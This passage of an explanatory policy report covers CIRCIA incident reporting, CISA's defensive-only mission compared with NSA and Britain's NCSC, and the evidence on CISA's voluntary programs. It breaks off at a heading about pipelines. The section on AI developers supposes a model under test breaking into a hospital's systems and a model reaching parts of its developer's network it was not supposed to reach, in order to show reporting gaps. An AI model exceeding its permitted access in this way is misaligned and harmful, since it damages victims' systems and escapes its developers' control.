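### Why Congress made incident reporting compulsory

CIRCIA followed two cyberattacks that showed how little the government knew about such incidents. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in a software update and used it to break into federal agencies and companies. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links mandatory reporting to both attacks and says Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. President Biden signed the law on March 15, 2022.

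More than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in force, along with data breach laws in every state. But most of them applied to one industry or one kind of data, and reports went to different agencies. According to a Senate committee's summary of the bill, no single agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure. If the same group attacked a hospital, a bank and a water utility in one week, three regulators might each learn of one attack, or none might learn of any.

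CIRCIA requires a company to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. A company that does not notice an intrusion for a year has therefore not missed the deadline. Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law would cover.

### The proposed rule of 2024

In April 2024, CISA published *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), which would require an organization in a critical infrastructure sector to report cyber incidents if it is too big to count as a small business under federal standards, which vary by industry. Organizations of any size would also have to report if they meet one of 16 criteria tied to particular sectors. These cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, for example, and water systems serving more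 than 3,300 people.

One of the criteria refers to facilities "subject to" CFATS. Because CFATS has lapsed, that wording now covers no facilities, and a small chemical plant could be left out unless it meets another criterion or CISA has rewritten the text.

Covered organizations would report only "substantial" incidents. These include a serious loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of their systems, a serious effect on the safety of their operations, and a disruption of their business. Less damaging unauthorized access would count only if it came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company or software vendor. The report would describe the flaw the attacker used, the attacker's methods, the defenses in place and the harm done. The organization would then have to keep the relevant records for two years.

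| CISA's estimate for 2023 to 2033 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Organizations covered | 316,244 |
| Reports | 210,525 |
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion |
| Cost to the federal government | $1.2 billion |

The industry cost averages about $4,400 per organization over the whole period. CISA expected the largest expense to be reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records. Filing reports accounts for less than half of the cost. Costs would be very different for a small-town utility that never has an incident and a large bank that has several.

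### What happens to a company that stays silent

CISA cannot fine a company for missing a deadline. It has to work through several steps:

1. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it asks for the information.
2. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue in federal district court.

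CISA can also refer a federal contractor to officials who can bar it from government business, which would hurt some companies more than a lawsuit would. Knowingly lying in a report is a crime under a separate law.

This power goes further than the 2021 subpoena for identifying the owners of insecure devices, because CISA can demand information about an incident from the company that suffered it. But CIRCIA does not let CISA order the company to improve its security, whereas under CFATS it could order a plant to fix its fence.

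### Can the government use a report against the company that filed it?

A company's report to CISA mostly cannot be used against it, and Congress designed the law that way to make honest reporting less risky. The public cannot obtain reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and filing one does not itself expose a company to liability. Regulators may not base an enforcement case on information obtained "solely" through a report to CISA.

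The word "solely" limits the protection. If a regulator learns of a breach from a company's disclosure to investors, it can act on that information. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* describes another exception, for regulators that expressly let companies satisfy the regulators' rules by reporting to CISA. The law firm warned that companies with several reporting duties might therefore not get the protection.

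A company also loses much of the protection if it makes CISA resort to a subpoena. Answers to an initial request receive protections similar to those for a report, but CISA can pass on answers to a subpoena if they suggest grounds for prosecution or regulatory enforcement. The law firm Alston & Bird flagged this possibility to clients. A company that has missed its deadline therefore has a good reason to cooperate at the first request.

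### The objections, and how well the replies answer them

Companies complained about the rule's breadth. In *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), Frank Balonis of the security firm Kiteworks called it the broadest cyber reporting mandate the federal government had ever proposed. CISA argues that the rule should be broad because attackers reuse their methods across industries, so a report from one victim can warn others, including organizations too small to be covered. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on CISA analyzing the reports quickly. A warning a month later would help few people, and GAO found that by 2026 CISA had already cut back its help with incidents in the chemical sector because it lacked staff.

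The complaint about duplication is stronger. According to Poireault, the proposal would cover 72,000 defense contractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes utilities that must report a single incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The overlap is growing. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes another set of federal rules with its own 72-hour deadline. In *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block criticized CISA for expanding reporting duties without harmonizing them with existing ones.

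CISA's remedy is an exemption that would let a company skip the report to CISA if it had already given another agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and if that agency had a formal agreement to pass it on. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But CIRCIA leaves other agencies' powers intact, so CISA cannot cancel or rewrite their rules. It must sign a separate agreement with each agency before companies that report to that agency can use the exemption.

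Enforcement powers could also make companies trust CISA less. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security firm CyberSheath, told Poireault that CIRCIA "will turn CISA into a meaningful enforcement authority". The protections for reports and the example of CFATS, which CISA's defenders can cite, don't settle the matter. The protections have gaps that a cautious lawyer will notice. Chemical plants got watchlist checks in return for complying with CFATS, while a company that reports a breach gets mainly the hope of better warnings. The best evidence would be a drop in what companies voluntarily share with CISA once the rule takes effect, or the absence of one, and CISA could start recording a baseline now.

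### Where the rule stands

CISA missed the legal deadline of October 4, 2025, for its final rule on incident reporting, and then a target of May 2026. SC Media attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House budget office for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

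The final text is not public. It may be narrower than the proposal because many commenters wanted a smaller scope and less burden, according to the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Companies can still lobby for changes during the budget office's review. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, Wiley Rein urged clients to request meetings quickly because the office often clears final rules within a few weeks.

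### Would an AI developer have to report?

The 2024 proposal would almost certainly cover a large frontier AI developer. It does not mention AI companies as a category, but information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the leading developers are far too big to count as small businesses. Many would also qualify because they knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. The proposal also covers makers of software that runs with special privileges or has direct access to computing resources, which could describe some AI agents. If CISA has dropped the size test from the final rule, these other criteria might still cover most of the big developers. A small laboratory with no government customers might not be covered.

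The proposal defines a reportable incident as one "experienced by a covered entity", so a covered developer would have to report only incidents that harm its own systems, operations or information. It would not have to report harm that its models cause only to others. The definition applies "regardless of cause", so it includes intrusions by a program as well as by a person.

| Event | Who would have to report under the 2024 proposal |
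|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the developer's servers | The developer, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial |
| A model under test breaks into a 300-bed hospital and disrupts its work | The hospital |
| The same model breaks into a small shop's website | Probably nobody |
| Criminals use a model to shut down a bank's systems | The bank |
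| A model tries to break into a system and fails | Nobody |
| A model gets into parts of the developer's own network that it was not supposed to reach | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because a cyber incident must happen "without lawful authority". A developer could argue that its own software, running on its own machines, cannot break into them. CISA could reply that nobody authorized the access. Even then, the developer would have to report only if the harm was substantial.

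The hospital case shows a larger gap in the proposal, whose definitions give the developer no duty to tell either the hospital or CISA. The developer may know within minutes that its model has entered the hospital's system, but the hospital may not find out for weeks, and its 72 hours to report would not begin until it reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. The proposal excludes security tests that a system's owner has requested, but that exception would not apply here, because the hospital never agreed to a test.

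A report from the hospital might not show that an AI model was responsible, either. Under the proposal, victims would describe the attacker's methods and identify the attacker if they can, but they would not be asked specifically whether an AI system acted on its own. The voluntary form that CISA updated in November 2026 covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to Mascellino. CISA could add a question about AI, since the proposal lets it request other information through its reporting form. Making developers report what their models do to other people's systems would take a broader definition of an incident, and probably a new law.

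## Why does CISA have no offensive mission, and does that earn trust?

After a serious cyberattack in the United States, CISA helps the victim recover and the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker. CISA has no offensive mission, meaning it has no legal authority to break into, spy on or disrupt other parties' computer systems. Supporters of this arrangement expect companies to speak more freely to an agency that has no reason to exploit the weaknesses they disclose. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on whether companies behave that way.

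### Who does what after an attack

President Obama set out the division of labor in July 2016 in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41. Lisa Monaco, his homeland security adviser, said companies and citizens too often had to ask "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

PPD-41 divides the government's response into three concurrent kinds of work. It names a lead agency for each when an incident is "significant", meaning likely to harm the country's security, economy, foreign relations or public well-being.

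| Work | Lead agency | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through the operations center that CISA later took over | Helping the victim protect its systems, finding others with the same weakness, advising on recovery |
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force | Investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker, looking for ways to disrupt the attacker |
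| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyzing threats and trends, finding gaps in knowledge, supporting efforts to weaken adversaries |

Suppose a ransomware gang locks the computers of a large water utility. CISA's staff would help the utility contain the damage and warn other utilities that run the same software. FBI agents would preserve evidence and try to identify the gang, while intelligence analysts would check whether a foreign government was behind it. Obama gave the FBI the lead on threat response because a foreign state is often at least a possible suspect in significant incidents.

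In the largest cases, the agencies form a coordination group, which can include private companies. The group does not change any member's legal powers, so CISA would not gain permission to hack the gang by working alongside the FBI.

PPD-41 does not give the National Security Agency (NSA) or US Cyber Command the lead on any of this work. Horizon, an organization that places technology experts in government, describes both organizations' roles in its June 2026 guide, *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* NSA intercepts foreign communications, and its director also oversees the security of classified and military networks. Cyber Command directs the military's operations in cyberspace. General Joshua Rudd heads both, so he is in charge of spying, attack and defense.

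### CISA has no grant of offensive power, but no ban either

CISA has no offensive mission because Congress never gave it one. The sections of the 2018 Act that set up the agency do not forbid it to hack anyone, but a federal agency needs legal authority for what it does, and CISA's listed duties are all defensive.

Congress took the definition of asset response almost word for word from PPD-41 and made that work part of the director's job. It did not do the same with threat response. The term appears in those sections only in the definition of asset response, which includes "operational coordination with threat response".

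Because of that clause, it matters that CISA is not banned from supporting offensive operations. CISA can pass what it learns from a victim to the people whose job is to disrupt attackers, which a strict ban might have prevented.

Without a ban on offensive work, CISA's defensive role is also easier to change. Congress could add an offensive mission to CISA's duties without repealing anything. The director must already carry out any other duties the secretary of homeland security delegates, although the secretary can delegate only powers the secretary has. A company that trusts CISA because it only defends is relying on a choice that Congress could change.

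### The fight over civilian or NSA leadership

When Congress debated cybersecurity between 2011 and 2013, NSA was the obvious alternative to the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *Cyber Bill Wouldn't Change NSA Power-Sharing Agreement* (2012) reported that the Pentagon had more money and better technology, but many Americans did not want the military looking through their private communications.

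The Obama administration proposed a bill in May 2011 that put Homeland Security in the lead. In 2012 a Senate bill would also have let the department regulate the security of critical private networks. Seven Republican senators rejected it and offered an alternative, SECURE IT. According to Urgent Communications' *GOP members reject Cybersecurity Act, propose alternative*, SECURE IT would have protected companies from privacy lawsuits when they volunteered threat data to federal centers, including NSA. The choice between the bills involved both who should lead and whether anyone should regulate, so a senator could prefer SECURE IT out of dislike for regulation without having any view on the role of intelligence agencies.

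The House had its own bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), which would have let companies give customers' information to the government, including the NSA. In April 2012 the White House threatened a veto in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, objecting that the bill "effectively treats domestic cybersecurity as an intelligence activity". The House passed the bill the next day. Its Rules Committee had blocked votes on amendments that would have kept the collection of domestic information in civilian agencies. One of the amendments' sponsors, Bennie Thompson, later cosponsored the bill that created CISA. In April 2013 the White House again threatened to veto CISPA unless the new sharing went through a civilian agency, according to EPIC's *White House Threatens to Veto CISPA Unless Privacy Protections Improved* (2013).

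Civil liberties groups argued mainly from privacy. In *Keep Domestic Cybersecurity Efforts in Civilian Hands* (2012), the American Civil Liberties Union invoked the principle that the military may not spy on Americans. It added that several people from the military side agreed with a civilian lead. Eric Rosenbach, a Pentagon cyber official, thought it almost certainly wrong to have "a foreign intelligence focus on domestic networks". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director who had wanted NSA in charge, accepted that the agency could assist under Homeland Security's leadership. The Next Web (2012) reported that by October 2012 even General Keith Alexander, then head of both NSA and Cyber Command, was describing Homeland Security as a main channel for companies' information.

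The administration still wanted the Department of Homeland Security to have NSA's help. A 2010 agreement let NSA give the department any help it needed, and Secretary Janet Napolitano said this would continue under the new legislation. The dispute was about who would deal with the public and answer for the results.

None of these bills became law. Congress settled much of the matter with the 2015 law that put NPPD, CISA's predecessor, at the center of threat sharing. By then, a different argument for separation had appeared, about secret software flaws.

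### Why an agency that hacks might stay silent about a flaw

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Obama appointed five outside experts, the President's Review Group, to review it, and they reported that December. Their argument for separating defense from spying began with a change in technology.

During the Cold War, NSA mostly listened to equipment that ordinary Americans did not use, so a weakness in a Soviet military radio did not endanger a hospital in Ohio. Today armies, governments, hospitals and banks use the same phones, operating systems and routers. If NSA's hackers find a flaw in a popular router, they may be able to use it to read a foreign ministry's messages, but a criminal who finds the same flaw can use it to break into a hospital's network.

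The military could once secretly order its own units to fix a weakness while it went on exploiting the same weakness abroad. Nobody can secretly order thousands of private companies to fix one. They have to be told about the fix, and adversaries will usually hear about it too. The government therefore has to choose between keeping the flaw secret, which leaves the hospital exposed, and getting it fixed, which may end NSA's access to the ministry. The group concluded that spying and defense now "conflict more fundamentally than before".

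The group feared that when one agency handles both offense and defense, defense is likely to lose. The agency's hackers who have found a way into a system "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". Senior managers notice a successful spying operation because it brings them new intelligence. They are less likely to notice the defenders' daily work, because nothing happens when it succeeds.

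An offensive mission could discourage companies from sharing information with the agency. Suppose a software maker finds a serious flaw in its own product and needs three weeks to write a fix. If it tells an agency that also hacks, it may be giving that agency a way to attack the product's users during those three weeks. A company that reports a breach would be describing its defenses to an organization whose job includes breaking into systems. Neither company can check how the agency uses the information, so either might say less or wait until the fix is out. The agency would then have less information to use in warning others.

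CISA does not face this conflict because it cannot use a flaw against anyone, so it has no reason of its own to want one left open. Officials from several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government holds or keep the flaw secret for intelligence or military use.

The Review Group advised the president to make NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also wanted different people to head NSA and Cyber Command. It wrote that ideally the directorate would have become the core of Homeland Security's cyber capability, but it expected Congress to resist moving the directorate out of the defense budget.

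The conflict of interest is hard to deny. The group based its prediction of how companies would respond on conversations with experts, who doubted that NSA was committed to defense. It did not count what companies had actually reported, or to whom.

Separation also has a drawback, as the group acknowledged. People become good at defending systems partly by learning to break into them. The group said attackers and defenders should therefore keep working together after the split. But the more closely they work together, the less reason a wary company has to treat them as separate.

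### NSA merged its defenders with its spies

Obama's White House did not follow this advice. Before the Review Group's report was final, it had announced that one officer would keep heading both NSA and Cyber Command, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). In February 2016 NSA went further and announced that it would combine its spying and defensive directorates in a single Directorate of Operations.

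The case for the merger was that staff who knew how to get into a network could tell the defenders directly what to look for. Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman, called the line between gathering intelligence and protecting American information "virtually nonexistent" in cyber work, Fortune (2016) reported.

Critics mostly accepted that the merger would help NSA internally. Henry Farrell agreed in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That's going to hurt its credibility*, but he expected it to damage the agency's standing with outsiders. *How NSA reorganization could squander remaining trust*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that NSA's defenders needed to work openly with private companies and would be "forever compromised" if the agency integrated them further with its spies.

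A former NSA director's account, which Fortune (2016) quoted in an earlier article, supports both sides. He said that in 2000 he had needed a defensive organization that "was, and was seen to be, committed to defense", but that the two missions had increasingly merged since then. He thought appearances mattered, but he was judging outsiders' views without having measured them. Testing the critics' forecast would require comparing how much companies told NSA's defenders before and after 2016.

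### What CISA can still share with intelligence agencies

If a company tells CISA about a weakness, the intelligence agencies may learn of it too. Under the 2018 Act, NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency can lend staff to CISA for "analytic functions and related duties". The secretary is responsible for receiving and analyzing intelligence from other agencies to identify terrorist threats, among other duties, and CISA's analysts must hold security clearances that fit their work.

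Information also passes from CISA to law enforcement. Under PPD-41, the first agency to learn of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. A company that calls CISA for technical help may therefore soon hear from the FBI, even if it does not want an investigation.

There are some safeguards. Staff on loan are there to help with CISA's own responsibilities, none of which is offensive. The department must protect material it receives under the 2018 Act from unauthorized disclosure and use it only for official duties. Under PPD-41, responders are to safeguard incident details and generally let the victim decide when to inform other companies and the public. But these rules do more to keep information from outsiders than from other parts of the government.

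Separation therefore gives a company a fairly narrow benefit. The people it talks to at CISA want the flaw fixed, and none of their colleagues at the agency hope to use it. But if they share the details with NSA, someone there might want to. The company may still benefit overall, because the same links give CISA intelligence about foreign hackers that the agency could not gather itself. An agency without links to NSA might be easier to trust but have less to offer.

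### Britain's defenders work inside a spy agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does much the same work as CISA, but it is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. If companies refused to deal with defenders who work alongside spies, the NCSC would probably struggle to get companies to contact it.

Victims evidently do contact the NCSC. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* reports that the agency handled 429 incidents in the year covered by its 2025 review. Of these, 204 were "nationally significant", up from 89 the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* reports that the 18 most severe incidents had a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. But these totals do not show how often the victim made the first contact, because the NCSC can also learn of an attack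 from intelligence or the police.

Companies use its other services as well. The NCSC site that hosts *Understanding the threat* (2026) also offers incident reporting, a scheme called Industry 100 that brings private-sector staff into the center's work, and Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, found that 35% of large businesses held the certificate, up from 21% a year earlier, but only 5% of businesses of all sizes did.

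A company can earn a certificate without admitting a breach to anyone, so Cyber Essentials is weak evidence of trust. Businesses in the same survey also said where they had reported their most disruptive breach of the past year. The figures below cover the 204 businesses that told someone other than a parent company or an outside IT provider, and each could name more than one place.

| Where British businesses reported the breach | Share |
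|---|---|
| Bank, building society or credit card company | 26% |
| Internet or network provider | 11% |
| Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting service | 9% |
| The government's address for suspicious emails | 7% |
| Police | 6% |
| NCSC, by name | Less than 0.5% |

The NCSC's share had been 4% the year before. Only 1% of all businesses named it as a source of advice on cybersecurity. The NCSC therefore does not seem to be widely used, at least among ordinary firms.

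The figures don't show that businesses distrust the NCSC, either. Some had contacted it without naming it, because it runs the address for reporting suspicious emails. Phishing was the most disruptive problem for 69% of the businesses that had suffered any breach or attack, and the typical cost was nothing. A national center that concentrates on major attacks would not expect many calls about such minor incidents. Among businesses that told nobody outside the company, 72% said the breach was too minor to report, 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference. Fear of a spy agency was not among the most common reasons.

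Britain's example therefore weakens the claim that defenders must be separate from spies to be useful to companies. It cannot show whether companies would share more with an independent NCSC, because Britain has no civilian equivalent of CISA for them to call instead. Like CISA, the NCSC relies mainly on advice. A researcher at RUSI, a London defense think tank, described it as having a "limited mandate" of guidance and support. Companies may be comfortable with the NCSC because it does not punish them, regardless of where it sits in government.

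### Whom do companies choose to tell?

There is little direct evidence. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same companies about whether they would take an unfixed flaw to CISA, NSA or the FBI, or studied what they did when they had one. Existing surveys cover related matters.

MeriTalk (2023) found that people who make cybersecurity decisions rated federal agencies, and CISA in particular, as the best sources of trusted and useful threat intelligence. This reflects well on CISA, but companies that trust the information they receive may be much less willing to disclose their own security problems. Only 40% of respondents called existing partnerships between government and industry very effective, and they named lack of trust as one of the biggest obstacles to sharing data.

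Another survey offers some evidence against separation. IronNet, a security company that Keith Alexander founded after leaving NSA, found that 92% of organizations would share more with the government if this helped it use political, economic, cyber or other means to deter attacks, MeriTalk reported. These respondents apparently liked the idea that their information might help the government retaliate. But they were answering a hypothetical question from a firm in the threat-sharing business, and agreeing didn't commit them to sharing anything.

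Companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to spying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Are Regulatory Fears Impeding Industry Cyber Sharing?* (2015) describes a Mayer Brown survey in which 44% of respondents said that fear of regulators had a moderate to significant effect on their willingness to share. CISA's lack of an offensive mission does little to reassure a company with that worry.

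CISA's experience suggests that a defensive mission is not enough to get people to respond to the agency. Most of the owners it warned about insecure devices in 2022 never replied, and chemical companies' trust in the agency faded with the staff cuts, although its legal mission had not changed. Both examples are small, but they suggest that keeping experienced staff matters a good deal, perhaps more than having no offensive arm.

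AI developers recently had to take a position on a similar choice. President Trump's order of June 2026 lets NSA's director decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models" because of their advanced hacking capability. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations instead. They favored the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had voluntary agreements with leading developers, so familiarity may have mattered as much as wanting to avoid a spy agency. A companion memorandum directs NSA's AI Security Center to seek partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. How many developers accept, and how much they then tell NSA, would be better evidence than any of these surveys.

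## Does voluntary help make infrastructure safer?

In one ransomware program in 2023, owners dealt with nearly half of the vulnerable devices that CISA warned them about. There is much less evidence of results from a pledge that about 300 software companies signed. CISA's published results rarely include a comparison group, so it is hard to tell what owners and companies would have done without its help.

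### Free scanning and ransomware warnings

CISA offers free vulnerability scanning to organizations that sign up. It checks their internet-facing equipment for known flaws and sends them regular reports on what it finds. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA has said that organizations using the service could cut their exposure by 40% within a year. But an organization that fixes 40% of its flaws may still be easy to break into, because an attacker needs only one way in.

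The scans also help CISA measure progress on its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of 37 basic, voluntary security measures that it published in October 2022 and has since revised. CISA found improvement on six of them over two years ending in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, including fixing known flaws and keeping industrial equipment off the public internet. For flaws that attackers were already using, repair times and the number of open cases fell by 50% for critical flaws and by 25% for high-severity ones.

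CISA can check all six goals from outside an organization's network. A scan cannot show whether a utility trains its staff or has working backups, so there is much less evidence about such goals.

The average number of known exploited flaws per scanned organization also fell over time. That average could have fallen without any repairs if the organizations that joined later had better security to begin with. An earlier CISA analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, avoided this problem by looking only at nearly 3,500 organizations that had enrolled before April 2022, and found positive trends on two goals. But early volunteers may care more about security than most organizations do.

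CISA's Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot warns organizations about flaws in their systems that ransomware gangs use, even if the organizations have not volunteered. CISA set it up in January 2023 because CIRCIA required it, according to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates*. The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* says a task force led by CISA and the FBI runs it.

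CISA sent 1,754 of these warnings in 2023. Owners then patched the device, protected it another way or took it offline in 852 cases (49%), CIO Dive reported. That is higher than the 27% of devices that appeared fixed after CISA used subpoenas to find their owners in 2022. But the comparison is rough, because the subpoenas mostly concerned different kinds of equipment and CISA judged repairs by a different method.

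A separate program warns organizations that a ransomware gang is already inside their network but has not yet locked their files. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* reports 3,368 such warnings in two years, 2,131 of them in 2024. These may be CISA's most valuable warnings, since the victim may have only hours to remove the attacker. However, the totals don't measure how many attacks the warnings stopped.

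### Would owners have acted anyway?

An organization that signs up for scanning has already decided to pay attention to security. It may also have hired a new security manager, or its insurer may have told it to improve. If its flaws then decline, the scanning may have caused all of the decline or very little of it. Some organizations probably sign up just after a scare, when their security is at its worst, and would have improved somewhat without CISA.

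Organizations don't choose to receive a ransomware warning, so the pilot has less of this problem. But companies routinely patch devices, and CISA did not report how many similar ones they fixed without a warning.

In 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested whether warning operators about a security flaw leads them to fix it. They found systems still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and randomly split the operators into two groups. They emailed one group and waited more than a week before emailing the other. In that time, about 40% of the first group fixed the flaw, compared with 27% of the second. The email helped, but about two-thirds of the repairs in the first group would probably have happened without it.

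If the same proportion held for CISA's pilot, the warnings would have caused fewer than 300 of the 852 repairs. The true number could well be higher, because many operators already knew about Heartbleed from the news, while CISA often warns about older flaws that owners have overlooked.

CISA could cheaply test whether its warnings make infrastructure safer. It cannot warn everyone on the same day, so it could warn owners in random order and compare those it had warned with those still waiting. It would have to warn the most dangerous cases first and leave them out of the comparison.

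Much of what CISA publishes is even weaker evidence of results. In *CISA 2025 Year in Review focuses on driving security and resilience*, Ribeiro lists more than 1,600 cybersecurity publications, 148 exercises and 371 million malicious connections blocked on critical infrastructure networks. One infected computer can try to reach the same server thousands of times, so even the number of blocked connections doesn't measure how many attacks CISA prevented.

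### The Secure by Design pledge

Scanning and warnings help organizations cope with flawed software. In 2023 CISA also began urging software makers to ship safer products, through a campaign called Secure by Design. On May 8, 2024, it announced a pledge whose first 68 signers included Amazon Web Services and Cisco.

The companies promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year of signing:

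- More use of multifactor authentication
- Fewer default passwords
- Fewer flaws of one or more common types
- More customers installing security updates
- A published policy on how outsiders can report flaws
- Fuller public records of the flaws they find
- Better tools for customers to detect intrusions

Each company could choose how to pursue a goal and how to show progress, so it could keep the pledge by making a small, measurable improvement.

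By November 2024, 248 companies had signed the secure-by-design pledge. Jack Cable, who helped lead the campaign at CISA, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the results had exceeded expectations. He estimated that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete, measurable progress. That is about 6% of signers if each report came from a different company. However, no signer had reached its one-year deadline.

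In *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, companies contacted by The Record said they had made significant improvements. But Bugcrowd, a security company that had also signed the pledge, wrote that many signers had not publicly shown tangible progress after six months, and suggested that lasting change might require regulation or purchasing standards. Bugcrowd sells services that help companies meet one of the pledge's seven goals, so it would benefit from more pressure on signers.

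About 300 companies had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge by April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). An undated version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists reports from only ten companies, though others may have published reports that CISA did not list. The page also states that CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

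Some of the listed improvements are substantial. Snowflake, a cloud data company, said it would block customers from logging in with only a password by November 2025. But in 2024 hackers used stolen passwords to take data from many of Snowflake's customers, so the company had a strong reason to make that change even without a pledge.

Cable said CISA would not remove companies that failed to deliver, because customers should be able to see who had not followed through. He hoped a missing report would embarrass a company. That could work if most signers published reports, but a missing report hardly stands out when nearly all are missing.

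A Dutch example suggests that leaving such companies on the list can mislead customers. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) discusses similar manifestos and coalitions in the Netherlands, most of which had no means of enforcement. Customers assumed that suppliers who had signed followed good practice, but some of those suppliers did not. The paper recommends clear rules for expelling members that fall short. CISA had planned to have an independent organization review companies' progress, which would also have helped customers see which companies were following good practice.

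### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 so that government and company specialists could plan for attacks and respond to them together. Members share what they are seeing, and CISA turns some of it into public warnings. By May 2024, the JCDC had 321 partner organizations from 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

*Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), a review by outside advisers on the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, was broadly favorable. People who briefed the advisers consistently said that JCDC had been valuable to national security. They pointed especially to Russia's war in Ukraine, when companies and the government exchanged intelligence in nearly real time. The advisers also credited JCDC with substantial help during the response to Log4j, a flaw in widely used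 software.

They found the rules for joining unclear and gave JCDC 60 days to write better criteria for taking part in information sharing. They also wanted it to focus on active and potential incidents rather than policy. CISA (2024) replied that it had begun including members more in daily work.

Several members made harsher complaints anonymously to Politico in February 2024. They said JCDC was mismanaged, was slow to act on tips and had too few technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. A security official at the Department of Veterans Affairs said in a webinar that the program was "still in its infancy", MeriTalk reported.

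The praise and the complaints are both testimony, and both could be accurate. A company that already had good contacts in Washington may have found JCDC very useful in a crisis, while a newer member waited weeks for an answer. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that members stopped because of information from JCDC. Such a count would be hard to make because large technology companies also share information with each other directly.

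### What is left in 2026

Most of CISA's voluntary programs still formally exist, but several have lost the people who ran them. The two officials who led Secure by Design resigned in April 2025, which put the campaign's future in doubt, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA still promotes the campaign's principles. It emphasized them in a review of software flaws from fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

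JCDC has a small federal staff and depended on contractors for much of its daily work. When a contract lapsed in July 2025, the number of contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, unnamed sources told Cybersecurity Dive. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut spending on JCDC and a related program by about $29 million, which CISA expects to save through cheaper contracts.

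The same request would cut CISA's penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into an organization's systems with its permission. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA could run 240 fewer tests, a cut of about 60%, which implies that roughly 160 would remain nationwide. CyberSentry, which places intrusion sensors on the networks of infrastructure companies that volunteer, would lose 75% of its funding. These are proposals, and Congress sets the final amounts.

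In July 2026, CISA also created ANCHOR-CI, a framework for sharing information and coordinating with companies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In October it released a four-year strategy, promising deeper partnerships (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). A new industry alliance wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). It is too early to judge any of these efforts by their results.

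### Pipelines: an order that held

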